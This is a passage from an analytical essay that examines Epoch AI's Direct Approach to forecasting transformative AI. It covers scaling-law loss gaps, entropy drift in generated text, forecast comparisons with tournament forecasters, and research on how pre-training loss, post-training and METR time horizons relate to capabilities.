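The gap in training loss, KL(p||q), is the rate at which evidence accumulates when the judge reads human text. When the judge reads the model's text, the rate is KL(q||p), which is generally different. Barnett and Besiroglu give a formula for each case, but the scaling law provides only KL(p||q), while k-performance concerns text the model wrote. Liu treats the two rates as approximately equal once the model is close enough to the human source.

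That is reasonable if the model is slightly wrong everywhere, but not if it makes rare, obvious mistakes. Suppose one token in a hundred in a model's output is a kind of mistake that people make once in a million tokens, and the text is otherwise perfect. Then KL(p||q) is 0.010 nats and KL(q||p) is 0.082, eight times as large. From the training loss, the Direct Approach would predict that an ideal judge needs 175 tokens. The formula for machine text gives 21. The true average on machine text is about 89, because the judge usually has to wait for a mistake, and the first one provides far more evidence than the 90% threshold requires. Sempere had raised the possibility of rare but clear tells, though he didn't expect them to cause much error. In this example, the Direct Approach overestimates the number of tokens by a factor of two, which corresponds to a factor of about 80 in compute on the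 published fit.

Small errors can also build on each other in long outputs. During training, a model always predicts the next token of a human text, but when it writes, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that the entropy of generated text can rise as the text gets longer, even when the model is accurate by the usual measure. The paper's bound on this drift grows roughly as √(εt) after t tokens for a model with a KL divergence of ε. At the gap of 0.0167 in the worked example, the bound allows a drift of more than 9 nats per token by the end of a paper-length text. That is several times Chinchilla's entire loss, so a small gap in training loss guarantees almost nothing about the end of a long text.

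*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured the drift in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued the opening of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' entropy per token rose steadily as they wrote, while their loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. For prose, the scaling exponent with model size was about −0.05, so a model ten times larger drifted only about 11% less. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size halved the drift.

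This is a problem for the Direct Approach, in which a hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the evidence available to the judge. If the drift is noticeable and barely shrinks with scale, a judge of long prose will keep finding evidence not reflected in the training loss, and the supposed upper bound on compute could be too low. The size of this effect is unknown, because a difference in entropy isn't a KL divergence and Cao and colleagues did not test whether people could detect the drift.

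Developers can reduce the drift through instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) or more conservative sampling, both of which Cao and colleagues found lower the entropy of generated text. Both also raise the loss on human text, so the output that people read doesn't come from the distribution that the scaling law describes. Cao and colleagues also proved that a model could in theory correct its entropy without increasing the loss, but their procedure is impractical.

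### The forecasts

To turn the compute requirement into a forecast date, Epoch AI projected spending on the largest training run, computation per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms. The product of the three is the effective compute available in each year. Epoch AI repeatedly drew random values for all the inputs and treated transformative AI as having arrived when the available compute exceeded the requirement.

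Epoch also adjusted the requirement itself in two ways. It shifted probability away from values near or below 10^25 FLOP, because training runs of about that size had not produced transformative AI. And because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, it multiplied the distance above 10^25, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30 and 10^39 becomes 10^35. Epoch chose the fraction 5/7 by judgment rather than deriving it.

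| Inputs | Median arrival | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's 2023 defaults | 2036 | 70% | 80% |
| Epoch's later defaults | 2029 | 85% | 91% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 66% |
| Tournament experts | 2052 | 49% | 74% |

The later defaults give a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2025 and 2084. Most of the move from 2036 to 2029 probably comes from a change in October 2023, when Epoch raised its assumed annual growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%. The new range is almost entirely above the historical range of 26–151% that Epoch cites. Epoch also slightly raised its estimate of algorithmic progress. In January 2024 it stopped assuming that transformative AI would arrive by 2100, which on its own would have lowered the probabilities.

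The last two rows of the table come from *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament, the XPT, in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 89 experts made predictions about catastrophic risks. Both groups expected much slower growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency than Epoch did. The model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when the superforecasters' figures replace Epoch's, and 65% when the experts' figures do. When asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75% and the experts said 16%.

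Part of this difference comes from definitions. The tournament's definition of transformative AI required a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak, while Epoch's model only requires enough compute for a training run. But when asked about cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, the forecasters still gave probabilities of only 13% and 25% by 2070. They did not forecast the compute requirement, so that part of the model remained Epoch's, and Hadshar thought they would very likely reject its assumptions.

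Epoch doesn't fully endorse the numbers either, warning that the outputs "should not be construed as the authors' all-things-considered views". When Barnett introduced the method, he said it would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he hoped it would improve on the existing alternatives. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett's broader argument for Epoch AI, gives a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043. Replying to a comment on that essay, he put his own estimate of the requirement at around 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude.

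Liu used the same method to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. With a slowdown of 10, GPT-4 could write about 150 words before a judge recognized it. Writing a 4,000-word paper, which is 27 times longer, without being recognized would take about two billion times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 cost 10 million dollars, that much compute would cost about 200 years of world output. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

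Liu's figure implies about 4 × 10^34 FLOP, close to the 10^35 that the published fit gives at Epoch's median inputs, so Liu and Epoch disagree mostly about price. Liu kept the cost of computation and the efficiency of algorithms at their 2023 levels, while Epoch assumed that both would keep improving. Liu's estimate also depends on the published fit, which had not yet been corrected. With the corrected fit, the same calculation gives a cost of roughly one year of world output.

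Epoch's later economic model, *GATE* (2025), takes the compute required for full automation as a user input instead of estimating it. Users could enter an estimate from the Direct Approach or another source. The model, to which Barnett and Besiroglu both contributed, links the compute available for training and running AI to the share of economic tasks that AI can automate, then feeds the extra output back into investment. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, more useful for studying the general dynamics of automation than for predicting quantities.

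## What pre-training loss tells us about capabilities

The Direct Approach infers what a model can do from how far its loss is above the irreducible loss. Researchers can test part of that inference by training models to different losses and measuring how well they perform tasks.

### People are poor at predicting text

Irreducible loss depends only on the text and the available context. It is easy to confuse with the loss a person would have when predicting the same text, which also depends on how well the person guesses. Neither loss measures how well someone does their work.

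In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess each next token in random passages from a collection of web pages, revealing the correct token after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, participants were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant. Practice helped little, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%.

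A model's loss depends on all its probabilities, not just its top guess, so the researchers also estimated human loss. People can't assign probabilities to 50,000 possible tokens, so 54 participants saw the true next token alongside one that a small GPT-2 model had generated, and said how likely each was to be the real one. From 1,640 comparisons, the researchers estimated that people had a higher loss than GPT-2 models with 117 million parameters.

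The size of this gap is uncertain. Participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Many tokens are also fragments of words, and the gap in accuracy shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have an advantage because they store more general knowledge than people. Still, Cover and King's betting experiment also suggests that models predict text better than people do. Their estimate of 1.3 bits per character is about twice the lowest losses of recent models, though on different text.

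GPT-2 therefore probably predicted text better than people in 2019, though it was much worse at writing a coherent article. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including those that differ only in details that don't affect quality. So a model can have a lower loss than a person without being able to do that person's job. It might also learn to do the job while its loss is still well above the irreducible loss, if most of the gap comes from details that don't matter for the work.

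### Evidence that ability follows loss

The best-known evidence that small improvements near the floor can matter comes from image experiments by Henighan and colleagues. They trained models to generate 32×32-pixel images, replaced the output layer with a classifier, and trained the models further to recognize the objects in labelled photographs. For a model with 10 million parameters, their fitted formula gives a generative loss of 2.41 nats, of which 2.20 is the floor. Making that model ten times larger lowers the loss by only about 2%. But the classification error kept falling as a power law well past the model size at which the generative loss had begun to level off.

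Loss and model size changed together in this experiment, so we can't tell which of them improved the classifier. Henighan and colleagues also suggest that generative training may help by preventing overfitting. Their mathematics models give clearer evidence, because models of different sizes with the same training loss performed almost identically on test problems, including ones harder than those in training.

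In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found the same for language. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they reached it with more parameters or more data.

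On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and mathematics word problems in each language, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Other researchers had argued that such sudden improvements come from all-or-nothing scoring, so Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions using the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The threshold remained.

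They express an ability of this kind as a function that is zero until the loss L falls below a threshold η. With unlimited data, a model then needs at least

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters to have the ability. The floor L∞ appears in this formula, so the uncertainty about its value matters here too. Suppose an ability appeared at a loss of 1.80 on the text that Hoffmann's team used. With the published floor of 1.69, a model with about 30 billion parameters and unlimited data would have it. With the corrected floor of 1.82, no model of any size would.

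The threshold of 2.2 applies only to one corpus and one tokenizer, and later models have largely solved the benchmarks. Du and colleagues also warn that further thresholds may not appear at larger scales. If they do, earlier scores won't help predict them, because a model whose loss is still above a threshold scores no better than guessing.

Developers forecast a large model's task scores by predicting its loss from the losses of smaller models, then converting that loss into a score. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre et al., 2024) fitted a power law between perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and the error rate averaged over many tasks. Averaging smooths out differences between tasks, and the relationship is much less regular for individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined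 published results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases.

### Equal loss with unequal ability

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Hong Liu, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues trained models on simplified datasets to the same, lowest possible pre-training loss and found that the models performed differently after fine-tuning. These models differed in size, training algorithm, or how long training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

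Du and colleagues reply that the theory behind this result applies only to models close to their minimum loss, and that large language models are far from it. They also study models that answer from a prompt, without fine-tuning. This is a fair defense of their findings, but it doesn't defend the Direct Approach, which extrapolates to models very close to their minimum loss. The 0.0167-nat gap in the worked example for a scientific paper is much closer to the conditions Liu and Xie's team studied than to those in Du's experiments.

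Average loss can also hide which tokens a model predicts well. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens, and ten of them, such as the choice of a lemma or the sign of a term, decide whether it is correct. The other 990 are routine and could be different without harming the proof. Model A gives each decisive token a probability of 0.9, while model B gives it 0.5 but is very slightly better at the routine tokens.

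| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each routine token | 0.306 | 0.300 |
| Loss on each decisive token | 0.105 | 0.693 |
| Average loss | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Chance of a correct proof | 35% | 0.1% |

The two models have the same average loss, but A is over 350 times more likely to write a correct proof. If B learned to predict the decisive tokens as well as A does, its average loss on the proof would fall by only 0.006 nats, which is a fifth of the standard error of the irreducible loss in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

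In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect in real models. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 120 invented facts and tested it on reworded questions. Between the fourth and twelfth passes through the data, the average loss rose by 60%, which would normally suggest serious overfitting, but accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. The model already predicted the typical token almost perfectly. The average loss rose because the model now gave very low probabilities to a few answers, often in fill-in-the-blank questions where it gave a question mark a higher probability.

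They also trained small models to imitate a teacher model that writes children's stories. One student learned only from the teacher's five most probable tokens at each step. It had the worst average loss of any student, 1.71 against the teacher's 1.44, but the lowest median loss and the highest score from an AI judge of story quality. It outscored a student that learned from all the teacher's probabilities by more than the margin of error, but its lead over the teacher was within that margin.

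Guo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.98 between average loss and the judge's scores among models trained from scratch in the ordinary way, but only −0.22 among the teacher and its students. These models are small and all scored low with the judge, but the contrast explains how Du's results and the contrary ones can both be right. Average loss is a good guide when models differ mainly in size and amount of training, because predictions of all kinds of token then tend to improve together, but a poor one when developers change the training method.

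Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, argue that only part of the loss falls predictably as models grow. They split the loss into one part that depends on where the correct token ranks among the model's guesses and two that depend on how the model assigns probabilities to those ranks. Of these, only the rank-based part followed a power law across 32 models, and its share of the loss was smaller in larger models. They suggest that this is why loss falls more slowly at large scales. The evidence is modest, since on Wikipedia text a power law explained 86% of the variation in the rank-based part and 84% in the total loss. Unpredictable text would also slow the decline, because no model can always rank the correct token first.

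### Long answers and repeated attempts

Developers now rely heavily on post-training, and often have a model make many attempts at a problem. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what a model's loss implies about its success when it makes N attempts and a checker picks out the best one. They assume that the human data contain correct answers reasonably often. From the KL divergence alone, the number of attempts needed to come within ε of the best possible success rate is then about

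N ≈ exp(KL / ε)

The KL divergence here is for the whole answer, so it usually grows with the answer's length. In the Direct Approach's worked example, a gap of 0.0167 nats per token over 5,600 tokens adds up to about 93 nats. By this formula, the model would need about 10^400 attempts to come within ten percentage points of the best possible success rate. The formula therefore provides no useful guarantee of success, even for a model that an ordinary expert could barely distinguish from a human scientist.

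This is a worst-case guarantee, and the same paper shows why real models can do much better. Suppose a coin lands on its edge once in a million tosses, and a learner that has seen a thousand tosses gives that outcome a probability of zero. The learner's expected loss is infinite because the coin will eventually land on its edge, but the learner is wrong about only one toss in a million. A few outcomes to which a model assigns very low probability can account for most of its loss while barely affecting how often it succeeds.

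Chen and colleagues therefore propose measuring coverage instead, which is how often the true probability of a response is at least N times the probability the model gives it. A model with few such responses has a good chance of producing a correct answer within about N attempts. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted success over large numbers of attempts better than KL divergence did.

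"The Coverage Principle" proves that next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves the loss. Pre-training may therefore prepare a model well for post-training even though its final loss predicts the result poorly. However, measuring coverage exactly requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows for human text.

### Progress since 2023

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can raise ability without making the model better at predicting human text. In the proof example, it would reward the attempts in which model B happened to choose all ten decisive tokens correctly, making those choices more likely. The reward does not depend on how well the model predicts ordinary web pages. Instruction tuning, another kind of post-training, even made that prediction worse in the experiments by Cao and colleagues.

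Extra computation at the time of use does not change the model's parameters, so the loss on human text stays the same, but it can improve results. With a hundred attempts and a reliable checker, model B's chance of a correct proof rises from 0.1% to 9%. Longer reasoning before an answer also improves results.

METR, an evaluation organization, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for the leading model in January 2026 and 12 hours for its successor, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress has continued but is getting harder to measure. According to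 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added tasks that take people much longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Time horizons are an uneven scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Almost all the progress since early 2025 has been above 30 minutes, outside the easier range.

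AI models have also improved quickly at mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning for the gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Developers also kept improving pre-training, and time horizons don't measure the two contributions separately. But a forecaster who looked only at text loss would have missed at least one major cause of the progress.

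### What this means for a bound on compute

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, the largest known training run at the time. The worked example for a scientific paper requires about 400 times as much compute under the corrected fit and about 40,000 times as much under the published fit.

For a training run of Grok 4's size, the scaling laws give a reducible loss of about 0.05 nats with the corrected fit or 0.085 with the published one. With Epoch's slowdown of 53, a judge would need about 1,900 or 1,100 tokens, respectively, to recognize the model's writing, which is two to three pages. Ten times more compute would raise this only to about 2,900 or 1,600 tokens, still much less than one scientific paper. These figures describe a model before post-training, so they don't predict how any released system writes. But they suggest that models could complete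 day-long software tasks well before they would have met the Direct Approach's criterion for writing a single scientific paper.

Epoch's forecast gives an upper bound on the training compute needed for an ability, so it is still correct if models acquire that ability with much less. But a loose bound is less useful for predicting when the ability will arrive. Epoch adjusted its estimate downward to allow for this, but measurements of text loss can't show whether the adjustment was large enough. The bound also excludes computation after training, which is substantial for a system that reasons at length or makes thousands of attempts.

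However, the forecast was about transformative AI, and success on METR's tasks is much weaker evidence of that. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because success is difficult to define or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

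Performance inside companies also appears to lag behind the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times longer than Google's. However, Newsroom America mentions an earlier METR study which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Even if that is right, faster research at one AI company falls far short of a change comparable to the industrial revolution, and both of Epoch's median dates for that change are still in the future.
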